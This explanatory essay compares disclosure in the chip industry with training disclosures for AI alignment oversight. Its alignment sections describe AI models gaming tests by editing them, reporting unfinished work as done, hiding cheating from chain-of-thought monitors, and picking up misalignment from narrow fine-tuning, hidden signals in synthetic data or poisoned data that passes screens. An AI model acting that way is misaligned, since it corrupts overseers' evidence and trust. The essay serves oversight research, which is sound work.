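Researchers from universities and TSMC proposed reporting three densities, for logic, memory and the connections between them. They worried partly that node names counting down towards zero would put off talented students by making the field look finished. However, they didn't specify how to count logic transistors. Moore's article gives 260 million per square millimetre in the group's example, while Moore elsewhere quotes 38 million from the group's published paper. If a company can choose how to count, its logic density could be as uninformative as its node name.

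Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, doubted that any single number could describe a manufacturing process, since customers care about performance, power and cost. But he thought an imperfect, agreed measure would be more useful than the current process names.

### The roadmap that rivals wrote together

For more than twenty years, chipmakers also shared their expectations for future technology. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* traces this to American companies' fear of Japan, which had overtaken the United States in semiconductor sales in the mid-1980s. The US industry association sponsored a first roadmap in 1992. In 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to help write an international one, the ITRS.

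Each full edition covered 15 years, or about five generations of chips. Groups of experts set targets for every stage of manufacturing, such as how fine a pattern the machines would have to print by a given year. Companies would develop the next two generations with their own money. The whole research community would share the work on the following two, and universities and government laboratories would lead on the most distant problems, which had no known solution.

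The roadmap set out what the industry would need and left each company to develop and keep its own solutions. It omitted market forecasts and plans for carrying out the research. Competition from Japan had given American companies a reason to share, because none of them could afford to solve all the long-term problems alone. Sharing also helped suppliers. In *Transistors Will Stop Shrinking in 2021* (IEEE Spectrum, 2016), the analyst Dan Hutcheson said suppliers had struggled to find out what chipmakers wanted.

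The last ITRS appeared in July 2016. The American association attributed its end to "waning industry participation" and an interest in other initiatives. Semiconductor Digest, a trade publication, said that each leading company had its own secret roadmap and little motivation to compare it with competitors'. Gargini has since led a successor that covers whole computing systems as well as chips.

### Fewer companies or fiercer competition?

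In 2001, 19 companies were making logic chips with the most advanced transistors. By 2016 there were four (Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries), according to Fudzilla, a technology news site. GlobalFoundries gave up on its 7-nanometre process in 2018, which left three.

The fall in the number of chipmakers could have ended the roadmap even if competition had not intensified. With 19 chipmakers and 50 important suppliers, it would take 950 separate conversations for every supplier to hear from every chipmaker, so a common document saves a lot of effort. With four chipmakers it would take only 200, and Fudzilla reports that the remaining companies could talk to their suppliers directly. They also didn't want to tell rivals their plans. Both the smaller number of chipmakers and this secrecy favored ending the roadmap, so we can't tell from its end how much each contributed.

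TSMC's papers are more useful for separating the effect of competition from that of the number of companies, because the same three companies were at the leading edge in 2019, 2022 and 2024. TSMC withheld its pitches in 2019, disclosed some dimensions in 2022, and withheld them again in 2024. The number of companies can't explain these changes. Competition might, since TSMC's lead and its rivals' plans changed from one generation to the next, but so might the preferences of whoever wrote each paper. Three papers from one company are too few to tell which. They do suggest that an industry with few companies doesn't have to be secretive, which fits the mixed evidence from other industries on concentration and disclosure.

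### Taking a chip apart

Laboratories can measure details of a chip that its maker won't publish. Technicians buy a phone or computer, remove the chip and dissolve its packaging. They then strip or polish away the layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. To see the transistors from the side, they cut through the chip with an ion beam. TechInsights, which sells this kind of analysis, has measured all the pitches it needed to calculate the density of one of TSMC's 3-nanometre processes. Jones's 2025 article draws on the company's work.

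US law protects the reverse engineering of chips. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gives the owner of a chip's layout the exclusive right to reproduce it, but lets other people reproduce it to teach, analyse or evaluate the ideas in it. They may then use what they learn in an original layout, though any patents on the chip still apply.

A chipmaker can keep its chips' dimensions secret only until products containing them go on sale, when anyone with the right equipment can measure them. TSMC presented its 2-nanometre process in December 2024 without disclosing the pitches, and planned to start production in the second half of 2025. Withholding the pitches therefore gained TSMC perhaps a year or so, but that delay may be valuable when rivals are finalising their own designs.

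Other facts stay secret for longer. A finished chip shows its dimensions and materials but not every temperature, chemical and step used to make it. It also doesn't reveal the yield, the share of chips that work, because defective chips never leave the factory. Jones dismissed a report that Intel's newest process had a yield of only 10%, citing two sources, but outsiders had no way to measure the yield.

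Customers of a closed AI model send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, so they never have a copy of the model to take apart. They can time the answers and test the model's abilities, as they could with an unopened chip. But the developer can watch the tests, change the model or close the account, while a chipmaker can't do any of this to a laboratory that has bought a phone containing its chip.

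Releasing a model's weights makes it more like a chip on sale, but the data mixture stays hidden, like the temperatures and chemicals used in a chip factory. An AI developer can therefore expect to keep its data mixture secret for much longer than TSMC can hide its chips' pitches, and has more to lose by publishing that mixture.

### When Washington asked for the data

In 2021, when a chip shortage was forcing car factories to stop production, the US Commerce Department sought a different kind of secret from chipmakers. On 24 September it asked companies throughout the supply chain, including foreign ones, to answer a questionnaire by 8 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) lists thirteen questions for producers and thirteen for buyers.

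Producers had to identify the products with the largest backlogs and, for each product, give the past month's sales, the top three customers, and each customer's share of sales. The department also asked about inventories, delivery times, spare capacity, and plans to expand. Buyers had to say which chips they struggled to get, how many days' supply they had, and how much production they had delayed.

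The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to compel answers under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. A company could mark information as confidential if it justified doing so and cited a legal basis, but it also had to file a public version without that information.

South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, objected that the request was "vast" and included trade secrets. *Korea backs Samsung, SK over US moves for defense law* (Kim, 2021) reports two commercial worries. Samsung sources said that large buyers such as Apple and Tesla negotiate their own prices and specifications, so sharing the data could weaken a chipmaker's bargaining position. Samsung and SK Hynix also didn't rule out that the information would help Intel, which Washington was thought to be backing. Keeping the data from the public doesn't address the second worry, because the US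 government is the suspected source of a leak to Intel.

Lee and Yang (2021), in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data*, add that leaks would hurt memory makers more than companies that make chips to order, because many devices use the same memory design. An analyst also warned that telling the United States about Chinese customers carried geopolitical risks. Taiwan was more conciliatory, with its economy ministry saying it respected American law but would help companies that faced unreasonable demands (Reuters, *Taiwan, on chip information request, says respects US laws*, 2021).

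The companies answered selectively:

| Company | What it submitted |
|---|---|
| TSMC | Two confidential documents and one public questionnaire, which omitted customers, inventories and bottlenecks |
| Samsung | Everything marked confidential, with customers and inventory volumes left out |
| SK Hynix | Part public and part confidential, with inventories by category |
| ASE (Taiwan) | A mostly blank public form and a confidential data sheet |
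| Tower (Israel) | Customers' industries, without their names |

TSMC's public form gave the shares of production and revenue that came from different types of chip, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021). The details about Samsung and SK Hynix come from Kim, Kim and Jung's *Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data*, which also reports that the carmakers Hyundai and Kia decided not to respond.

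Even the confidential filings seem to have left out customers' names. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021) says the US government compromised by accepting totals for categories such as cars, PCs and mobile devices. The compromise was sensible because the Commerce Department could look for a shortage of car chips without knowing which carmaker bought from whom. According to Kwon's *Moon Seung-wook, Minister of Industry, Urges US Commerce Secretary*, Korea's industry minister then asked that the request never be repeated, and Commerce Secretary Raimondo promised to guard the trade secrets strictly.

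In January 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce published *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, which combined more than 150 responses. For the chips that were hardest to get, buyers' median inventory had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five. The main bottleneck was a lack of factory capacity. The report identified the worst shortages by process name, including 40, 90 and 180 nanometres. Such names are evidently still useful for labelling types of product, even if they are poor measurements.

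Raimondo said the survey had found no evidence of hoarding, one of the suspicions that prompted it. Shepardson (2022) reports in *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices* that she also admitted the department hadn't gotten what it needed "in a few instances" and wouldn't say which companies had complied. The public could learn how severe the shortage was, but not whether any particular chipmaker had been candid.

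The department had so many responses that it could protect individual companies by publishing medians. That would be harder with the few companies at the leading edge of chips or AI. If a government published the average of three companies' figures, each company could multiply it by three, subtract its own figure and learn the total for the other two. With only two companies, each would learn the other's figure.

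## Which disclosures do outside alignment overseers need most?

Outsiders who check whether an AI model pursues the goals its developer intends can be selective about which facts about training they seek, judging each by what they could conclude from it and what a rival would gain from reading it. Similarly, in 2021 the US Commerce Department could find out which chips were scarce without learning who bought them.

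Disclosures should be prioritized by how useful they are to overseers, so the table lists them from most to least useful for alignment oversight. Who gets to see each one should depend on how much rival developers would gain from it.

| Disclosure | What an overseer could conclude | What a rival would gain | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether training shaped the model's written reasoning | How far to trust that reasoning as evidence | Very little | Public |
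| What post-training rewarded, including scoring faults the developer found | Which kinds of misbehaviour to test for | Little from a summary, but years of work from the full set of tasks | Public for the summary, auditors for the tasks |
| Overlap between training data and tests | Which test results to discount | Almost nothing | Public |
| Which models generated the synthetic data | Whose traits the model may have picked up | Little, unless a generator is unreleased | Public for released generators, auditors for others |
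| Training compute | Whether legal duties apply, and how fast training is getting cheaper | A better idea of the developer's efficiency | Public for a range, a regulator for the exact figure |
| Pretraining loss | How fast models are improving before reinforcement learning | An idea of how far ahead or behind it is | Public |
| Data mixture and filtering methods | Mostly where to look next | Months of experiments | Auditors, through structured access |
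| Names of web sources | Very little about alignment | Very little | Public, mainly for copyright owners |

The order is a judgement, since nobody seems to have measured how much each fact improves an audit. Facts near the top help overseers interpret evidence they already have, such as test results. The mixture and the source names describe what went into the model, and nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from such a description.

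### Did training shape the written reasoning?

Overseers who can read a reasoning model's intermediate steps can search them for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a unique but fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The paper notes that models that cheat often write phrases such as "Let's hack" beforehand.

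Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. On hard tasks, a Transformer needs the text as working memory because it can't do enough steps in sequence in a single pass through its layers. On easier tasks, it may tend to write out its reasoning without needing to, which makes the reasoning less dependable as evidence.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of its behaviour. Suppose a developer rewards a model for code that passes tests, and the model learns to cheat by editing the tests. If the reward depends only on the result, training doesn't push the model to disguise its cheating. If the developer also penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by writing about it less, and its reasoning looks clean in both cases.

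An overseer who doesn't know about the penalty can badly misread a monitor's results. Suppose the monitor finds no mention of cheating in 1,000 transcripts, but the model cheats 1% of the time.

- If the model mentions its cheating 80% of the time, the chance of finding nothing is 0.992^1,000, or about 0.03%. A clean result is strong evidence that the model cheats less than 1% of the time.
- If training has reduced that to 5%, the chance of finding nothing is 0.9995^1,000, or about 61%. A clean result is then almost worthless.

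Korbak and colleagues also describe less direct kinds of pressure, so an overseer would need answers to several questions:

- Did any reward depend on the reasoning itself, such as its length, style or use of offensive language?
- Did the people who rated the model's answers also see its reasoning?
- Did the developer use a monitor that reads the reasoning to find and repair faulty training tasks? Over several training runs, this could favour models whose cheating the monitor misses.
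- Does the model do some of its reasoning in a form other than text?

A developer could answer these questions on a single page, and a rival would learn very little from the answers. This disclosure therefore comes first and can be made public.

A "yes" to one of these questions doesn't mean the model is unsafe. Researchers don't know how much pressure makes written reasoning misleading, and Korbak and colleagues think some training on the reasoning might make models safer. They therefore want developers to test how well monitors can read each model's reasoning and to publish the results in its system card, the safety report released with the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two inexpensive measures, legibility and coverage, which a general-purpose language model can score. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage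 is how much of the reasoning behind the answer appears in the text.

Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether developers should show models' raw reasoning to every user, because public embarrassment might push developers to train that reasoning to look safe.

### What else did post-training reward?

Post-training can have effects far beyond the task it is meant to teach. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) on one narrow subject can make a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains that many such experiments train the model on something openly bad, such as writing insecure code.

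Training data can cause problems even when it looks harmless. Betley's group has also produced broad misalignment by training on biographical facts that were each innocuous. In another experiment, training on archaic bird names led some models to adopt a 19th-century persona.

The damage is broad but uneven, so an overseer who tests only a few subjects may miss it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity while reading a test question, measured before the narrow training, could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Varying the learning schedule didn't produce a clearly better-aligned model that had learned the narrow task equally well.

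This is a good reason to give auditors access to both the finished model and the version from before post-training. If Zhang and colleagues' method works on frontier models, auditors could use the earlier version to choose which questions to ask. They would also need to know about small, specialised datasets that a developer might think too minor to report.

The scoring rules are equally important. A developer might reward a model for closing customer complaints quickly and later find that it closes them without solving them. An overseer who knows this would check whether the model also claims to have finished other kinds of work when it hasn't. The developer can describe the fault and how it was fixed in a paragraph, without releasing the task. Rivals would gain much more from the tasks, which took the developer years to build, so only auditors should see those.

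This disclosure would be the most useful if it were complete. It ranks second because a summary includes only what the developer noticed and chose to report, whereas a developer can say fairly definitely whether it scored the written reasoning.

### Which model wrote the training data?

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up traits from such text even when the text seems to have nothing to do with them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open-weight models:

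1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on these examples without mentioning the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

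One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model biased toward wolves. Anyone screening those numbers for references to wolves would have found none.

The effect is fragile, however. The 50.4% result came from a student whose standing instruction, in both training and testing, introduced it as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. When Nief and colleagues removed this instruction for the test, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect also depended on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was weak if the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights.

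A frontier developer that retrains all the weights may therefore have little to fear from this effect. But Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation also held for those models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains them. They therefore worked only with open-weight models, which left a question about the safety of widely used commercial models unanswered.

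Other work suggests that overseers should ask whether the teacher and student models share a base model, and how much of the teacher's synthetic data the student trained on. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the standard subliminal learning experiment as one in which both models start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect also occurs in models that process images, with 2 billion to 7 billion weights, and grows stronger as the student trains on more of the teacher's data.

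Identifying the teacher is also useful because a student trained on its ordinary answers will copy ordinary faults, such as flattery or overconfidence, even without any hidden signal. If auditors have already found a fault in the teacher, they know to look for it in the student.

A developer gives rivals almost no useful information by naming a released model whose outputs it trained on. Naming an unreleased one would reveal that it exists, and perhaps that it is good enough to teach other models, so a developer could reasonably tell only auditors. A company that had trained on a competitor's outputs in violation of its terms, as Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing, would have a legal reason to stay silent, but that would not justify withholding the name from overseers.

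### Why a clean dataset isn't enough

Checking the data itself may not let overseers avoid all these questions, because a screen can miss harmful data. Developers do screen their data, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues produced data that passed a screen similar to those Anthropic uses and still made a small research model misaligned. They deliberately gave the attacker an advantage, so the result doesn't show how often screens miss harmful data.

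A developer who tests a suspicious dataset alone and finds no harm could also be wrong about its effect in the full training mix. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes harmful training examples that had little or no effect by themselves but took effect once the researchers added clean data.

A list of sources is even weaker evidence. It can't show whether someone tampered with a page, how the developer combined the sources, or what the model learned from them. The data mixture is more informative, since pretraining also affects behaviour, but overseers would usually need to run experiments to find out what a given mixture does. The mixture is therefore a low priority for overseers who only read disclosures, though auditors investigating a specific fault might need it badly.

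### Had the model already seen the test?

Overseers can't infer a model's safety from its training data, so they rely heavily on tests of the finished model. If the training data included the test questions, the model can look more capable on a mathematics test, or safer on a safety test, than it is.

Suppose a safety test has 200 scenarios, and a model misbehaves in 10% of unfamiliar ones but never in those it saw during training. If half the scenarios appeared in the training data, the model misbehaves in 10 of the 200, and its published failure rate is 5%. An overseer who knows which ones appeared there can look at the other 100 and find the true rate of 10%.

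Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed this overlap, not even IBM, the top scorer. Proprietary cost is a poor explanation, since a rival can't build anything with an overlap figure. Competition for customers is a better one, because a developer that publishes its overlap gives readers a reason to discount its scores while its rivals' scores go unquestioned. Some companies also may not have measured the overlap, since finding it takes work.

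A figure for the overlap between training data and a test means little unless the developer explains how it was measured. Developers can search their training data for long runs of words from the test, but this will miss translations and paraphrases. Synthetic data makes the problem worse, because a model that has seen a test can generate close variants of its questions. Reinforcement learning tasks may also closely resemble a safety test without sharing a sentence with it. A developer should therefore publish which data it searched, including the post-training data, and how close a match had to be to count.

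If an evaluator gives the developer private test questions to search for in its training data, the questions are no longer private, so the evaluator would need to run the search itself.

### Why laws count operations

Legislators use the number of operations needed to train a model to decide which models deserve scrutiny, though this count provides no information about a model's goals. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls compute a useful proxy for capability, because models trained with more of it tend to do better on benchmarks. A developer can also estimate the count before training begins, when there is no model to test.

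The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a possible systemic risk. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses 10^26, the figure in the bill when Anthropic endorsed it. At the prices in the earlier example, the final training run would cost about $14 million at the EU's threshold and $140 million at California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that American bills often add a test based on compute cost or revenue, while EU regulators can also designate smaller models.

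In 2025, researchers worried that these compute thresholds would soon cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cited estimates of about 30 public models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26, and forecast how many would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Estimate, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
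| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI similarly expected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to 80.

Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure pointed to the opposite problem, that a compute threshold of 10^26 would miss most of that year's Claude models, although some were among the strongest available. According to backslashN, many used considerably less compute. Anthropic prefers a threshold of 10^25, which it put forward in its proposal for mandatory independent testing, as Quartz (2026) reported in June.

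The disclosure also showed how unreliable outside estimates can be. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, originally estimated that Opus 4's initial training took 3 × 10^26 operations, and revised the estimate after the disclosure. The original figure was at least three times Anthropic's ceiling, if the ceiling applies to that model. When developers don't publish figures, forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold depend on such estimates. With an error this large, a model can appear to be covered by the law when it isn't, or the reverse.

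### What happens when strong models need less compute?

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. Nesov supposed that one of Anthropic's largest models, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and guessed that methods developed since then were about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could match it with 10^26 operations. If methods kept improving threefold each year, the same capability would take about 3.7 × 10^24 operations three years later, which is below the EU's threshold.

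Training that needs less compute is also easier to hide. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 10,000 chips for about 29 days, a tenth as many chips as the 10^26 run in the earlier example. backslashN worried about what this means for Plan A, a proposal in which developers share their training methods publicly while inspectors monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If small clusters are enough, inspectors have many more places to watch. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which Anthropic's ceiling doesn't establish.

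Kumar and Manning considered a threshold covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year, which is a manageable number. But this threshold rises whenever anyone trains a larger model. If the largest run used 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^26, and most of the Claude models would fall even further below it.

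A law could set its threshold by capability instead of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale without assuming any relationship between capability and compute. However, regulators can't score a model before it exists, and overlap between the benchmarks and the training data can distort the score. A low compute threshold that triggers capability tests would probably work better than either measure alone.

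Post-training also makes models harder to count. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training. That works for tracking large training runs, but overseers need to treat the two separately. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. A rule that ignored post-training could exempt a developer from reporting the training that changed its model's behaviour most.

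### Why keep compute reports?

Although compute is a worse guide to capability than legislators hoped, regulators should still collect compute figures. Without Anthropic's figure, outsiders would have kept overestimating how much compute a strong model needs. A regulator with exact counts for every developer could compare them with test results each year and see how quickly compute thresholds were becoming obsolete.

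A breakdown of compute by training stage would also help alignment overseers. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may drift away from readable English if developers greatly increase the compute they use for reinforcement learning that rewards only results. If that training's share of compute rose from 10% to 50%, an overseer would have reason to test the reasoning again, but the total alone would not reveal the change.

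Rivals could learn something about a developer's efficiency from an exact training compute figure, particularly if they also know the number of weights. The developer could instead publish a range, such as 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and give a regulator the exact number and the breakdown. Outsiders could still see which legal thresholds the model has crossed, as long as none falls within the range.

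Pretraining loss can reveal efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. thezvi quotes Tenobrus, who works at METR, as preferring loss to compute alone for this reason. Cotra, Denain and a colleague needed only 13 figures from OpenAI to detect the acceleration of 2026. But a developer could manipulate its loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was.

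Loss ranks below compute because developers measure it in different ways and it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica argues that outsiders should pay at least as much attention to the share of new model development that AI does, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring these systems.

### Copyright owners need different facts

An overseer who wants to know why a model deceives its users needs different disclosures from a novelist who suspects that a developer copied a book. The novelist wants to know whether the book was in the training data, where the copy came from, and whether the developer paid for it. Those answers would hardly help the overseer, who may learn more from a full account of what post-training rewarded, which might not mention any books.

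The small size of post-training datasets makes the mismatch worse. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens and post-trains it on 10 billion, and the law requires it to name every source that supplies at least 1% of the text. Only sources of about 100 billion tokens or more would qualify. All the post-training data together would make up about 0.1% of the text, so the developer could comply without naming any source of the data that taught the model how to behave.

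The transparency index avoids this problem by scoring data sources and compute separately. AI21 Labs was open about how it acquired its data but not about its compute, so its disclosures could satisfy readers who care about copyright without giving alignment overseers what they need. A law written only for copyright owners would probably have the same result.

The interests of copyright owners and alignment overseers can conflict. A copyright owner may want a developer to delete pirated books, while an overseer investigating a fault in a model may want the developer to preserve the exact dataset. A developer facing lawsuits also has a reason to keep few records of its data, which would make later investigations harder. Legislators could let auditors keep restricted copies or detailed records, but a copyright law wouldn't provide for that unless its drafters had considered alignment.

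Both groups would benefit from a way to search the training data without copying it. A novelist could look for sentences from a book, and an evaluator for questions from a safety test. Neither would need to know the proportions in which the developer mixed its sources, the detail that rivals would most like to see.

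## Can the law force publication when rivals are reading?

A developer that publishes voluntarily may help rivals that stay silent. A law can remove that disadvantage by making all of them publish. California and the European Union both now require a training-data summary, a public description of the kinds and sources of data behind a model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the Californian law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. (The company is now called SpaceXAI, but the case keeps the old name.)

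### Twelve topics and no exemption for secrets

California's governor signed the law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in September 2024. It covers generative AI systems available to Californians, free or paid, including those released since January 2022. A developer must post its summary before releasing a system and before any update that materially changes what the system does. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. It exempts only systems used solely for security, flying aircraft or federal defence.

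The summary must cover at least twelve topics, listed in PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Seven require some description:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- how many data points they contain, with ranges allowed for datasets that keep changing
- the types of data points
- any cleaning or processing
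- the period of collection
- the dates when the developer first used the datasets

The other five are closer to yes-or-no questions. The developer must disclose whether the data includes copyrighted or similarly protected material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information, whether it bought or licensed any datasets, and whether it used synthetic data.

The law counts fine-tuning as training, so a developer can't leave out its post-training data. But none of the listed topics covers what post-training rewarded, how much the data overlaps with safety tests, how much compute the developer used, or the proportions in which it mixed its sources. Even exact dataset sizes wouldn't reveal those proportions, because developers repeat some sources and use only part of others, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.

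Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. The law protects them only by requiring no more than a "high-level summary", and it doesn't define how detailed that summary must be. By contrast, SB 53, California's frontier AI law, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

AB 2013 also sets no penalty of its own. California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to do so. The attorney general had issued no guidance by January 2026, when *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reviewed the case.

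### How general are the summaries?

Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. OpenAI had already named the first three sources in its brief 2025 description of GPT-5's data, so the law seems to have added little beyond a mention of synthetic data and a date. Because the summary combines systems, readers can't tell how one model's data differs from another's.

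xAI published a summary the day after it sued, as a precaution. It also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, and the company considers that it reveals no trade secrets. Sokhansanj describes the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic as high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so".

An illustrator who suspects that xAI trained its Grok models on a particular drawing could learn from such a summary what kind of source and which years to check. The summary wouldn't show whether the drawing was in the data. Similarly, an alignment overseer could learn that OpenAI used synthetic data, but not which model generated it.

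### Did xAI have a secret to lose?

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case continued. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. It argues that competitors would immediately acquire any source they were missing. Its example is legal text. Many developers might use the courts' own websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a legal information website, or the Government Publishing Office.

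This argument has some force for obscure or private sources, which a rival can't find by crawling the web itself. Someone who has assembled an unusual archive of legal briefs may lose an advantage by naming it. The argument is much weaker for a phrase like "public internet data", and xAI's example was hypothetical.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI hadn't alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. The complaint acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

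A company in this position has to describe its secret precisely enough for a judge to recognise it without making it public. Courts can arrange this, and xAI's motion cites an order protecting OpenAI's training data from disclosure in a copyright case, so xAI could presumably supply the details confidentially. It may still do so, because Bernal ruled only on whether xAI had shown that it would probably win.

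The judge also decided that xAI was entitled to sue, because it clearly didn't want to disclose any more and the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it.

### When does disclosure take property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (Blackmun, 1984), the Supreme Court's leading opinion on the subject, confirmed that trade secrets can count as property.

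Monsanto spent over $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell pesticides. Congress later let the agency publish much of this data and use it to assess competitors' products. Whether that was a taking of Monsanto's property depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
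|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about the confidentiality of safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Possibly, unless the company was compensated |
| After 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality only within limits that allowed disclosure of safety data | No |

The Constitution protects a company's reasonable expectation of secrecy. xAI began developing its models in spring 2023, about nine months before legislators introduced AB 2013. It released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the governor signed the law in September 2024, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 afterwards. Its claim to an expectation of secrecy is weakest for data it chose after the signing, when it knew it would have to publish a summary. Sokhansanj thinks applying the law to older models could strengthen the claim.

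Hattingh is less sympathetic even about the older models, because AI regulation was new and there was no tradition of protecting summaries of this kind. On that view, xAI was in much the same position as Monsanto before 1972, when the law did not address the issue. However, Monsanto had chosen to give its data to an agency in exchange for permission to sell, whereas xAI had kept its information to itself.

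*Monsanto* also weakens one of xAI's main objections, that AB 2013 mostly benefits competitors and so has no valid public purpose. The company in that case argued that the pesticide law took its data for a private purpose. The Supreme Court disagreed, even though competitors might benefit most directly, because Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and get new products to consumers sooner.

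But the pesticide law also gave a company exclusive use of its data on a new active ingredient for ten years, and it required a competitor that relied on most other data within 15 years to offer compensation. The EPA could enforce this because competitors relied on the data openly, in their own applications. An AI developer that copied a filtering method from a rival's summary wouldn't have to tell anyone. Monsanto could also claim compensation from the federal government for any taking, which is why the Supreme Court wouldn't block the law. xAI says that AB 2013 offers it no compensation.

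### The recipe for a cigarette

xAI also relies on a more favourable case about tobacco. Massachusetts passed a law in 1996 requiring manufacturers to list the additives in each brand, in descending order of quantity. The state could then publish a list if this might reduce risks to public health. As Torruella (2002), in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly*, recounts, tobacco companies had tried and failed to work out each other's formulas from chemical analysis. Nobody disputed that the lists would make this much easier.

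A federal appeals court struck the law down. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the court considered the health benefits speculative and the harm from losing the secrets enormous. Massachusetts had also offered the companies no substantial benefit in return. Permission to sell a legal product didn't count as one, although in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court had treated permission to sell pesticides as a fair exchange for data.

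California could argue that developers accept disclosure when they choose to do business in the state. *Monsanto* supports this argument and *Philip Morris* undermines it, but that ruling came from a different regional court and doesn't bind the one now hearing xAI's appeal. The argument is also weak for models released before AB 2013 existed, since a developer can't go back and decide not to offer them.

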